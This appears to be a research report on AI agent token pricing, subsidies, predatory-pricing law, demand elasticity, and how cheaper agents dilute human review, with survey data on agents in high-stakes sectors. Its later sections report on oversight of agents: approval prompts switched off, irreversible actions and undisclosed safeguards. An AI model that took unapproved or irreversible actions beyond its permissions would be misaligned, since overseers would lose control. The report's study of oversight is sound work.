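The average coding task in the engineer's log cost 67 cents on Opus 5.5. If it used the same number of tokens, it would cost 29 cents at Meta's standard rates and 1 cent on the Contributor tier. A month of that engineer's work would cost $94 at the standard rates and about $3 on the Contributor tier.

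Tunguz (2026), an investor, calculates in *The Ads Model Reimagines AI APIs* that Meta is in effect paying $1.24 per million tokens of data, assuming 30 input tokens for each output token and no caching. With the coding task's cached tokens included, the discount comes to about 21 cents per million, but almost all of those tokens repeat text Meta has already received. Meta gives up about $4 per million tokens of new text. It recovers that money only if the data adds more than the discount to the value of its future models, or replaces data it would otherwise have bought. Tunguz puts the cost of a worked example from a human expert at $5 to $50, compared with 28 cents for the record of one coding task. This comparison makes Meta's data look like a better bargain than it is, because the coding record, unlike the expert's example, may not have been checked by anyone.

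Of the metered prices, this tier's is the most likely to be below the cost of serving. The energy estimate by Vartziotis and colleagues implies that handling the cached text in such a task takes about 18 watt-hours. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost 0.18 cents. Meta charges 0.25 cents for all the cached text, which leaves very little for chips. The estimate is for a different model, though, and Meta's could be much more efficient.

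The discount is also large enough to matter at scale. *Day 0 support*, a notice from LiteLLM, whose software connects customers to many providers, gives no end date for the offer and lists a limit of 100 requests a minute for each team, which allows 20 tasks a minute if each task takes five requests.

High-stakes deployers would struggle to use this discount safely, however. The hosting company Vercel advises developers to keep personal data, clients' code and secrets off the Contributor tier, and warns that an agent may read neighbouring folders and send Meta more than the developer intended. A hospital or bank that followed this advice would pay the standard price for most of its serious work. A careless one could leak confidential records while saving 97 per cent on the coding task.

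### Filling chips already paid for

A provider with idle computing capacity can gain immediately from a low price. Suppose that $8 of the $10 serving cost pays for chips the provider has already committed to, and the other $2 is for electricity and other running costs. A sale at $4 is below average cost, but it leaves the provider $2 better off than if the chips sat idle, without any need to raise the price later.

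Discounting spare computing makes sense only while the chips would otherwise bring in no revenue, and only if customers who would have paid full price don't get the discount. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that it had little to spare. A provider that has to rent more chips to serve discounted customers can't justify the discount this way.

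### Impressing investors

All the motives so far require the company itself to profit eventually. *Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) describes a strategy in which it may never do so. Venture capitalists, who fund young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously, give a startup the money to sell below cost and take customers from its rivals. The venture capitalists then sell their shares at a profit to new investors who expect the startup to raise prices later. They keep that profit even if the new investors turn out to be wrong.

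Wansley and Weinstein's main example is Uber, which raised about $24 billion from private investors and used it to subsidise fares and drivers' pay. It lost at least $3 billion in each of the three years before it went public in 2019, and it first made a profit in 2023. Passengers could easily switch to a rival's app, so Uber had to keep fares low to maintain its market position.

The strategy works best when outsiders can't see a company's costs. Wansley and Weinstein note that private companies don't have to publish their accounts, which helps them pass off a subsidised price as the result of greater efficiency. Anthropic gave up much of that secrecy with its prospectus, which shows revenue well above computing costs. Their explanation fits OpenAI in 2025 better, since it depended on investors to cover its total costs. But OpenAI's resemblance to Uber is limited, because it probably earned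 more from its customers as a whole than it spent serving them.

### Who pays for the losses

Investors are the most visible source of money for below-cost pricing. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic received 74 per cent of all venture capital in February 2026. Cloud companies are another source. According to the same article, Microsoft reportedly sold OpenAI computing at below-market rates, so Microsoft's shareholders may have borne part of the cost of a cheap OpenAI service.

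Google and Meta can draw on their advertising profits to cover losses on AI. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (June 2026) reported that Google had cut its entry-level AI subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month. Google could afford to lose money on the plan, but the price cut doesn't prove that it does.

On flat-rate plans, light users also help to pay for the heaviest ones.

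How long a low price can last depends partly on which of these groups is paying. Venture investors can stop funding a company within months if they lose confidence. A profitable parent company can cover losses for years. A plan that relies on light users can continue indefinitely, unless those users switch to a cheaper one.

### When low prices break the law

Predatory pricing means selling below cost to drive out or weaken rivals. Competition law covers harm to competition, not customers' reckless use of a cheap product, so a lawful price could still contribute to the safety problem.

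In 1975 the American legal scholars Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed that courts presume a price unlawful if it is below average variable cost, the average of the costs that rise and fall with output. Appeals courts took up the approach quickly, according to a speaker on a conference call transcribed by The Capitol Forum. For AI, variable cost is close to serving cost, but it depends on the period measured. Chips under a long contract are a fixed cost over one month but a variable cost over two years, because the provider could have leased fewer of them in that time. The same price might therefore pass the test over one month and fail it over two years.

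The leading American case is *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision about cigarettes. Someone who sues a rival over low prices must prove that the prices were below "an appropriate measure" of the rival's costs and that the rival was likely to recoup its losses by raising prices later. The Court did not define the measure of costs. The later profits must exceed the losses, including the return the money could have earned in the meantime. The Court reasoned that predatory pricing without recoupment gives customers a bargain.

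Brown & Williamson had 11 to 12 per cent of the cigarette market. If all the cigarette companies later raised their prices together, it would receive only that share of the extra profit, so the industry would have to earn about $9 extra for the company to recover each $1 it had lost. By the same arithmetic, an AI provider with a third of the market would need the industry to earn $3 extra for each $1 it lost.

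The recoupment test is very hard to meet. *Bringing Reality to the Law of Predatory Pricing* (Hemphill and Weiser, 2018) reports that American predatory pricing claims have fallen into disuse since the decision. *The Oldest Antitrust Attacks on Low Prices* (Hovenkamp, 2026) defends a strict approach. Standard Oil was notorious for cutting oil prices to ruin competitors, but Hovenkamp argues that it never raised them again, and that petrol prices rose only after the government broke up the company in 1911. Wansley and Weinstein, however, argue that the test misses cases in which investors cash out before the company recoups its losses. Their account of investors' incentives is persuasive, but proving that it applies to a particular company would require evidence of what its backers intended.

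European law is easier to break in one respect and harder in another. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), nobody has to show that the seller could recoup its losses. But the rules apply only to a dominant company, one that can act largely independently of competitors and customers. A lasting market share of 50 per cent or more is normally evidence of dominance, while dominance is generally unlikely below 40 per cent. A dominant company's price then falls into one of three ranges:

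- Below average variable cost, the price is predatory.
- Between average variable cost and average total cost, it is predatory if it is part of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition.
- Above average total cost, it is lawful as far as predatory pricing is concerned.

The Commission may use a product's long-run costs instead of total cost. These would include training the model on sale but probably not training its successor. The hypothetical provider described earlier had $67 million in revenue, at most $65 million in long-run costs, and $105 million in total costs. Whether its price fell in the middle range would therefore still depend on the disputed $40 million.

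No price that companies now pay for agents looks likely to meet either standard. Anthropic's revenue is well above its serving cost, and it had only about a third of the business market, according to survey figures from one of its investors that Fortune (2026) reported in February. OpenAI had 25 per cent and Google about 20. Meta's Contributor tier might be priced below variable cost, but Meta is far from dominant in AI. An American claim would also struggle to show that the provider could recoup its losses. Du estimates that DeepSeek went from nothing to 13 per cent of the market in 18 months, which suggests that a provider trying to charge monopoly prices would soon face new competitors. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other in September.

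Free ChatGPT accounts come closest to the European definition. Localogy's *ChatGPT Market Share Dips Below 50% As the AI Market Fragments* (2026) puts ChatGPT at 46.4 per cent of active chatbot users, while Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) puts it at 56.6 per cent of web visits. ChatGPT could count as dominant on the second measure, and a price of zero is below any variable cost. But the Commission can assess free and paying users together, and OpenAI's total revenue probably exceeds the variable cost of serving both. A case would then require evidence of a plan to reduce competition. In the United States, a plaintiff would also have to explain how OpenAI could outlast Google, which has about a quarter of chatbot users and far larger profits to spend on a price war.

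## How does a lower price change the use of agents and the checking of their work?

Companies use agents more when tokens get cheaper, though price explains only part of the recent growth in use. A lower token price gives companies no reason to check a particular task less carefully, but if they run more tasks without adding reviewers, each task gets less attention. Human review has declined in this way at a software company whose output grew quickly, though its programmers never had to pay for tokens themselves.

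### How much more people buy when AI gets cheaper

Price elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. (Economists usually write it as a negative number.) If it is above 1, total spending rises as the price falls. This is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. Even when elasticity is below 1, a lower price can give reviewers more to check, because their workload depends on how much work the agents do rather than on total spending.

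Estimates for AI range from less than 0.1 to 1.1. They all use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between hundreds of models.

The lowest estimate of how strongly use responds to price comes from *State of AI* (2025), by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Using records of more than 100 trillion tokens, they plotted each model's total use against the average price its users paid. A 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. But their trendline compares models of very different quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 55 times as much per token as IBM's small Granite 4.0 Micro, and customers used it roughly 8,000 times as much. Those customers were paying for a better model, so the comparison hides whatever effect the price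 had. Aubakirova and colleagues don't claim to have measured cause and effect.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) dealt with differences in model quality by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. Across 32,539 daily observations, the price elasticity of demand was 0.55 before they allowed for differences between models and 1.08 when they compared hosts of the same model. It was 1.11 when they also allowed for each host's lasting advantages and each model's daily swings in popularity. Some of that response comes from OpenRouter's software, which often picks the host automatically and takes price into account.

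However, a developer who moves a job to a cheaper host isn't giving agents any more work. A lower price changes fewer customers' decisions about whether to use AI at all than about which host to use. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the market-wide elasticity to be substantially smaller than 1.1 in the short run. They say the effect could be larger over several years, because firms take time to decide how to use a new technology.

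Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, compared 261 model versions week by week from February 2024 to May 2026. After adjusting for each version's scores on capability tests, they estimated a price elasticity of about 0.7. When they looked only at versions whose own price changed, the estimate was 0.36, with a margin of error that included zero. Providers rarely change the price of a version once it is on sale, so the second estimate rests on few price changes. About half of customers' eventual response happens within five and a half weeks.

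Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their elasticity estimate of 0.7 may be too low because they found no source of price changes unrelated to quality. A seller facing that elasticity could earn more by raising its price, since its sales would fall by a smaller percentage than the price rose. Either the true elasticity is higher, or providers are charging less than would maximise their current profit, as they would if they were trying to win market share.

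| Comparison | Elasticity | Growth in use if the price halves |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, ignoring quality | 0.06 | 4% |
| The same version before and after a price change | 0.36 | 28% |
| Different versions, allowing for capability | 0.7 | 62% |
| The same model from different hosts | 1.1 | 114% |

Use has grown far faster than any of these can explain. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, about 13,700-fold. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability fell by 71 per cent a year, or about 26-fold over that period. Even at an elasticity of 1.1, that price fall would have multiplied use by only 37. OpenRouter's own popularity doesn't fully explain the growth either, because its volume grew no faster than the number of tokens Google reports processing.

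*Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an analysis by the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450 per cent. Bain's analysts put the growth down to companies upgrading to newer models and giving agents more complex work. Better models probably account for much of the growth that people attribute to cheap AI, but these totals would look the same if demand responded much more to price in the long run than short-run estimates suggest.

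More tokens don't always mean more tasks. *The Headless Firm* (2026), a paper on how AI may change the boundaries of companies, argues that cheaper tokens lead people to buy longer reasoning, including reasoning that checks earlier steps. A task that uses ten times as many tokens still produces only one result for a reviewer to check.

### When an extra task costs nothing

These elasticities are for customers who pay by the token. On a flat-rate plan, an extra task costs nothing until the subscriber hits the usage limit. That limit and the subscriber's time hold down use, but an agent that runs unattended takes very little of the subscriber's time. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped subscribers from running OpenClaw, an agent tool made by another developer, on their plans and moved that use to metered prices. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026)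 quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as writing that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

Employees often pay nothing to use AI, even when their employer pays for every token. A provider's price then affects their use only once whoever controls the budget reacts. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said the company had used up its 2026 AI budget in the first four months. Uber then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month, according to a Bloomberg report that Rogelberg cites. That is nearly seven times what the engineer in the coding log would have spent at the metered prices used earlier, so the cap would restrain only very heavy users.

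Some employers went further and rewarded employees for using more AI. Tangermann reported in April that technology executives were rating employees' productivity by the number of tokens they used, a practice nicknamed "tokenmaxxing". Rogelberg names Meta and Amazon among the companies that encouraged heavy use. Such a reward works like a negative price, because running one more task can improve an employee's rating even when the result is useless.

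Rewards for token use could also weaken checking directly. An employee earns credit for starting three more agents but not for spending half an hour reading one agent's work. But having a second agent review the first one's work also uses tokens, and much of the extra use is presumably harmless busywork. Neither article reports any measurement of errors or review time. The practice does show that employers can push use past the point where it is worth the money, even without a subsidy from the provider, because they subsidize it themselves.

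### What a deployer gains from one task

*The Headless Firm* treats the cost of an agent's task as the computing plus the expected harm. However cheap the computing becomes, the harm still grows with the value of the transaction. Adding the benefit of the task and the cost of human review gives the deployer's net gain:

*gain = B − q × T − w × m − s × h × a(m)*

A task brings a benefit *B* and uses *T* tokens at a price *q* each. A reviewer paid *w* per minute spends *m* minutes checking it, which leaves a chance *a(m)* of an accident. An accident does harm *h*, and the deployer bears a share *s* of that harm.

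An extra minute of review costs the deployer *w* in wages and makes an accident slightly less likely. Adding minutes is worthwhile until the next one would reduce expected harm by less than *w*. The token price is not part of that comparison.

Suppose the chance of an accident is 2 per cent without review and each minute of review cuts it by about a tenth, so that *a(m)* = 0.02·e^(−*m*/10). A reviewer costs $60 an hour, and each accident costs the deployer $5,500. The best review time for the deployer is then 24 minutes, whether the tokens cost 67 cents or $67. That time does depend on the reviewer's wage and the deployer's share of the harm. If other people bore four fifths of the harm, the deployer would stop after about 8 minutes.

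The token price affects which tasks are worth doing. In this example, review costs $24 and the remaining risk another $10, so a task pays if its benefit exceeds $34 plus the cost of tokens. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar "participation threshold", which more work crosses as tokens get cheaper.

A lower token price reduces the threshold more when tokens make up a larger share of the total cost. For the 67-cent coding task, halving the token price lowers the threshold from $34.67 to about $34.33, which will hardly change anyone's plans. For a long run that uses $20 of tokens, the threshold falls from $54 to $44. For a task that needs no review and could do no harm, it falls by half.

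By this reasoning, a price cut increases the use of agents mainly in work that needs little checking, because in high-stakes work the reviewer's time and the risk should make up most of the cost. One exception is the team of Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president at Nvidia, who told Axios that computing cost it far more than its employees did. A deployer that ignores the harm is a more worrying exception. If it also skips review, it will see a dangerous task as no more expensive than a harmless one and respond to a price cut in the same way for both.

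### Forty hours of review

Now suppose the deployer's review team has a fixed 40 hours a week. At 100 tasks a week, each task gets the ideal 24 minutes. If tokens become cheaper, more tasks pass the threshold. When the number reaches 180, the same team can give each task only about 13 minutes.

| | 100 tasks | 180 tasks, same team | 180 tasks, larger team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review hours a week | 40 | 40 | 72 |
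| Minutes of review per task | 24 | 13.3 | 24 |
| Chance of an accident per task | 0.18% | 0.53% | 0.18% |
| Expected accidents a week | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.33 |

The deployer's accidents rise from one every five or six weeks to 0.95 a week. If the team had grown in proportion to the work, accidents would have risen only in line with the number of tasks, to 0.33 a week. The other 0.62 accidents a week happen because each task gets less review.

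With these numbers, the deployer would save money by hiring more reviewers, because another 32 hours of review a week would cost $1,920 and prevent about $3,400 in accident losses. It might still not hire them, either because trained reviewers are hard to find quickly or because different managers control the budgets for tokens and staff. It also has less reason to hire if somebody else bears the harm. If each accident cost the deployer less than about $3,100, the full 32 hours would cost it more than they saved.

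A manager who looks at the average harm per task could easily miss the problem. At 180 tasks, the average task carries $29 of expected harm to the deployer, but adding one more raises the total by about $68 because it also leaves slightly less time to review each of the others. A task worth $50 would look profitable based on the average but would lose money.

The result also depends on how good the reviewers are. If they needed five times as long to reduce the risk by the same amount, so that the chance of an accident were 0.02·e^(−*m*/50), the same change would raise accidents from 1.2 to 2.8 a week. Accidents would be more frequent both before and after the change, but the risk per task would rise by only about a quarter, because the lost review time would have prevented few accidents.

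If tasks grow in proportion to tokens, going from 100 tasks to 180 would take a price cut of about 41 per cent at an elasticity of 1.1, and about 57 per cent at 0.7. At 0.06, tokens would have to become almost free. Providers have cut prices by more than half within months, so the example isn't far-fetched.

The risk added by below-cost pricing, though, depends on how much of the price cut comes from selling below cost. If Anthropic raised prices by the 4 per cent it needed to cover its total costs in the first nine months of 2026, an elasticity of 1.1 would reduce the 180 tasks to about 172 and the expected accidents from 0.95 to 0.86 a week. Nearly all of the added risk would remain, because it would come from tokens that are cheap to produce, not from tokens sold at a loss. OpenAI needed prices 2.6 times as high in 2025, which would have cut use by about two thirds at the same elasticity.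 But nobody has tested these estimates on so large a change, and many customers would have switched to a cheaper provider instead of giving up agents.

### Cheap tokens also pay for checking

Lower prices also make it cheaper to have a second agent review the work, write tests for it or repeat the task for comparison. For the team with 180 tasks, these automated checks could offset the loss of human attention.

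After 13 minutes of human review, the chance of an accident is 0.53 per cent per task. To bring it back to 0.18 per cent, an automated check would have to catch about 66 per cent of the errors that reviewers missed. If it did, 13 minutes would also be the best amount of human review at $60 an hour, and the shorter review would be a sensible saving rather than neglect. To bring the weekly total back to 0.18 accidents despite the extra tasks, the check would have to catch 81 per cent of the missed errors.

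Price rarely stops companies from checking high-stakes work. When each task still carries $29 of expected harm, a 67-cent automated check pays for itself if it catches more than about 2 per cent of the remaining errors. At ten times the price, it would need to catch only 23 per cent. A company facing that much expected harm should have been buying automated checks before tokens became cheap.

The price of tokens matters more in low-stakes work. If an error costs the deployer $50 and happens in 2 per cent of tasks, the expected harm is $1 per task, so human review at a dollar a minute isn't worthwhile. An automated check at $1.50 would cost more than the harm it could prevent. At 67 cents, the check is worthwhile if it catches more than two thirds of the errors, and at 10 cents, if it catches more than a tenth. Cheap tokens therefore add the most protection where the harm is small and frequent.

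Whether automated checking outweighs the extra volume depends on which errors it catches that people miss. A checker that misses the same errors as a hurried reviewer adds little, however many times the deployer runs it. People may also cut back their own checking too far once they have an automated checker. If a checker caught 66 per cent of errors but the team reduced its own review to five minutes, the chance of an accident would be 0.42 per cent per task, more than twice the original level.

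Automated reviewers can also create work, because somebody has to read their comments and decide which are right. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed software developers to test whether those who used AI for review had less trouble with the volume of code. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the problem. However, interviews suggested that developers turned to the tools because they already had too much to review, so the results don't prove the tools are useless.

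### More code, fewer human comments

Programming is the best place to test this reasoning because the work leaves detailed records. A programmer submits a change to a shared project as a pull request, and a colleague usually reviews it before someone merges it into the main code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools with no token limit. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer.

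Monthly pull requests per developer roughly doubled, from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI, using coworkers as a control, and attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase to the tools. They can't tell how much of the remaining increase also came from AI, because it occurred among all the developers at the same time.

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

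| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month while approving twice as many without comment. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. This is close to the pattern in the worked example, except that the company also bought a great deal of automated checking.

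The harm expected from the example did not appear. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If reviewers' total hours had grown only 1.5-fold, the time per pull request would have halved, and the formula above would give about 3.5 times the risk per task. Automated reviewers would then have had to catch around 70 per cent of what human reviewers now missed to keep the risk per task from rising.

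Perhaps they did. Or perhaps human review had caught few serious errors even before, since silent approvals were so common. The damage may also take longer to appear. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss outages, security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. Their results rule out a sudden collapse in quality but provide little evidence about rare, expensive accidents, which matter most in high-stakes work.

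The study is also weak evidence about price. Developers could use as many tokens as they liked throughout, so a change in the price they faced can't explain why they used more. By the end, the company was spending about $19 on tokens for each pull request, more than ten times as much as the previous July. Its managers accepted a much larger bill because they wanted more output. The study supports the link between more output and less human checking, but it doesn't show whether cheaper tokens would cause these changes.

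*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found similar evidence in a wider sample of between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in public AI research and development projects. AI-written changes were typically about 8 percentage points less likely than other changes to have had a formal human review. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. But human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change, including those with no sign of AI, as one would expect if AI-written code takes reviewers' attention away from other code.

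A company short of reviewers can also let work wait. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, matching each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted the full range of tools, including agents that work unattended, made 180 per cent more commits (small saved changes to a project) and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases (finished versions that users install). In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose but their total use did not.

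Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the drop-off to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, a measure of how readily one replaces the other, is 0.25. At that value, if AI output becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to human work, producers use only about 2.5 per cent more of it for each hour of human work. Because AI output does not easily replace human effort, a lower AI price makes reviewers' time more valuable, which gives companies a reason to hire more reviewers.

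A bottleneck like this can protect users, because code that never ships can't harm them. But if commits rise by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, the average number of commits per release slightly more than doubles. Some of the extra work may be waiting in a queue or abandoned. The rest is reaching users in larger batches, and the study doesn't directly measure the quality of that software.

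## How far have agents reached high-stakes work, and what safeguards do they have?

Agents now work in health care and banking and help run live software, mostly in supporting roles. They fetch records, prepare paperwork and diagnose faults, and a person usually makes the decision. Coding agents have more freedom, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts switched off. Most agents seem to have some safeguard, but developers publish little about how well these work. The most familiar safeguard, asking a person to approve each action, did badly in a controlled test.

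### How many companies use agents

Governments regularly survey businesses about AI but rarely count agents separately. One exception is *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses with at least five employees for DSIT, Britain's technology ministry. Between February and May 2025, 16 per cent of businesses used AI, and 7 per cent of those users had agentic AI, or about one business in ninety overall. The figure is old for a fast-moving subject. It also misses agents that employees had started using on their own, because the interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology.

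Newer surveys contain less information about agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to a US Census Bureau survey, which roughly a tenth of the businesses approached had answered. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, asked businesses about six kinds of AI technology in June 2026, but not about agents. The other two surveys in the table come from Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) and the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026).

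| Survey | Date | Businesses using AI | Figure for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, UK | February to May 2025 | 16% | 7% of AI users |
| Bonney and colleagues, US | November 2025 to February 2026 | 18% | None |
| Statistics Canada | Second quarter of 2026 | 19.2% | 28.2% of AI users, including chatbots |
| ONS, UK, 10 or more staff | June 2026 | 35% | None |
| New York Fed, service firms in its region | August 2026 | 61% | None |

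The Canadian figure works out at about 5 per cent of all businesses. But the category is "virtual agents or chat bots", so it includes website chatbots that only answer questions.

Even the figures for AI in general depend heavily on who answers. The ONS cites a survey of senior executives in which 78 per cent of American firms reported using AI, more than four times the Census figure. Large firms use AI more, so giving them more weight also raises the share. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the 18 per cent of American firms that use AI employ 32 per cent of the workforce. The wording of the question also affects the figures. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, instead of only in producing goods or services. Some of the growth in reported use across that date may come from the new question.

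Surveys of agent use tend to come from companies with something to sell, and they often count experiments together with working systems. The consultancy McKinsey found in mid-2025 that 62 per cent of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents. In a survey by the software vendor ChapsVision, *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), 51 per cent of respondents said they had agents in production, but only 24 per cent had what the vendor would call a true agent. If that gap is typical, about half of the agents companies report are really chatbots or fixed scripts.

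Attitudes seem to be changing faster than practice. PYMNTS (2026) reports that the share of product chiefs at large companies who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3 per cent in August 2025 to 63.3 per cent in November. Both percentages would fit a panel of 60 people (59 refusing in August and 38 in November), so the drop may reflect the views of about twenty executives.

Price does not appear to be keeping most of the remaining companies from adopting AI. Businesses that had not adopted it told the New York Fed that it didn't suit their work, or that they worried about privacy and accuracy. Cost was among the reasons they gave least often. At the median service firm that used AI, only 17 per cent of workers used it.

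### How much agents do without a person

The best evidence on how companies limit their agents comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the teams had agents in full production and six were running pilots. The researchers also surveyed people who build agents, and analysed the answers about 86 systems in production or pilots. Of the 60 builders who answered a question about autonomy, 68 per cent said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, including 47 per cent who said fewer than five.

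Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the system where mistakes do no real damage. The teams said they set these limits because of concerns about reliability. They also said that running costs were negligible compared with the cost of the experts who would otherwise do the work, so they could afford the most expensive models. Cheaper tokens would not have resolved these companies' reliability concerns, and cost was not a real obstacle to their using agents.

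The sample probably makes the industry look more careful than it is. Pan and colleagues recruited through professional networks and events for agent builders, and companies could decline to be interviewed. A company that had connected an agent to its payments system without considering the risks was unlikely to volunteer.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through the company's models. Of these calls, 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard and 73 per cent from agents with a person involved in some way, while 0.8 per cent looked irreversible. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

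These are shares of actions, and a task contains many actions. If a company's agents matched the average of 0.8 per cent irreversible actions and took 50 actions per task, 1,000 tasks would include about 400 irreversible actions. Most would be harmless, since Anthropic counts even an email to a customer as irreversible.

The classifications also come from Claude, because Anthropic's privacy rules prevent its staff from reading the underlying data. Claude classified each call in isolation, so it could have missed a human review later in a customer's own software or counted a simulated action as real.

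Humans were involved in 67 per cent of calls on complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent on the simplest. In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which is plausible. But not every interruption is supervision, since in 17 per cent of cases people stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

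### Sector by sector

*How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines what agents could do in each line of work by classifying 177,000 tools that developers have published for agents using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other software. Most tools that take actions support medium-stakes jobs such as computer administration. Finance is the big exception, with far more high-stakes tools than this pattern would predict. Published tools aren't necessarily used, though. Tools for finance and business management make up 18 per cent of the total but 5 per cent of downloads.

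In **health care**, agents mostly handle information and paperwork. One team in Pan and colleagues' study built an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. The agent always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. A second model rates the confidence of each answer. Experts check the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest, so some answers may go out unchecked. Errors come to light late, as financial losses or delays for patients, so a decline in checking could go unnoticed for months. Published medical tools can process images but not authorise prescriptions, although a few tools for managing medication exist.

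Agents have reached further into **finance**. It was one of the leading fields in Pan and colleagues' survey, named for 44 per cent of deployed systems. Several of the researchers work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, however, and their contacts may have tilted the sample. Systems that deal with outside customers typically require a person's approval at critical steps. Anthropic's data include a group of agents that trade cryptocurrency with very little human direction (7.7 out of 10 for autonomy), though the company can't tell whether those trades were real.

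Much less is known about **critical infrastructure**. None of these studies counts agents that control power, water or transport. Anthropic found agents that respond to fire emergencies and others that move reactive chemicals around laboratories. Some of the published tools are for navigating drones, but any of these examples could be tests rather than real deployments.

We can infer little about public services from the low adoption figures for businesses, because business surveys generally leave out government, and DSIT's also excluded health and education. Some agent products hold FedRAMP High authorisation, which clears a cloud service for sensitive work in US federal agencies. This shows that an agency could buy the product, but not which decisions the agency would let it make.

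Practice varies most in running **live software**. One team in Pan and colleagues' study uses an agent to investigate faults, but the agent can only read the system and write a report, and engineers make the changes. Another team gives its agent write access but first puts every change through automated checks in a sandbox. Anthropic's data also include agents that install bug fixes on websites already serving customers, with a middling autonomy score of 4.8. A company can move from cautious read-only access to riskier write access by changing a few permissions on the same agent.

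### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It has entries for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, but 135 of the 240 entries are empty because no public information was found. Tools for building workplace agents were the least documented, with 66 per cent of their entries empty. Claude Code was the only product with all eight kinds of information.

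| Safeguard or safety information | Findings for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Way to pause or stop the agent | 20 document one; 4 that run on their own do not |
| Isolation from other systems | 9 document it |
| Detailed record of the agent's actions | 10 provide one; 6 more give a summary of reasoning |
| Monitoring of use | 12 provide none, or only a warning about usage limits |
| Internal safety results | 25 publish none |
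| Testing by outsiders | 3 document it |

An empty entry in the index doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. Staufer and colleagues read documents and tried demonstrations but did not test the agents, and only four developers sent substantive corrections. The index also leaves out specialised products and agents that companies build for themselves, so it probably misses many of the agents used in hospitals and banks.

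The gaps matter most for workplace agents because their makers leave much of the safety work to the customer. HubSpot, which makes marketing and sales software, requires approval for its agents' actions by default. But a customer can set an agent to start when data changes and run in the background without approval. At least six products in the index work this way, starting when an email arrives or a database changes. Neither HubSpot nor the customer is in a good position to judge the risk, because HubSpot can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model.

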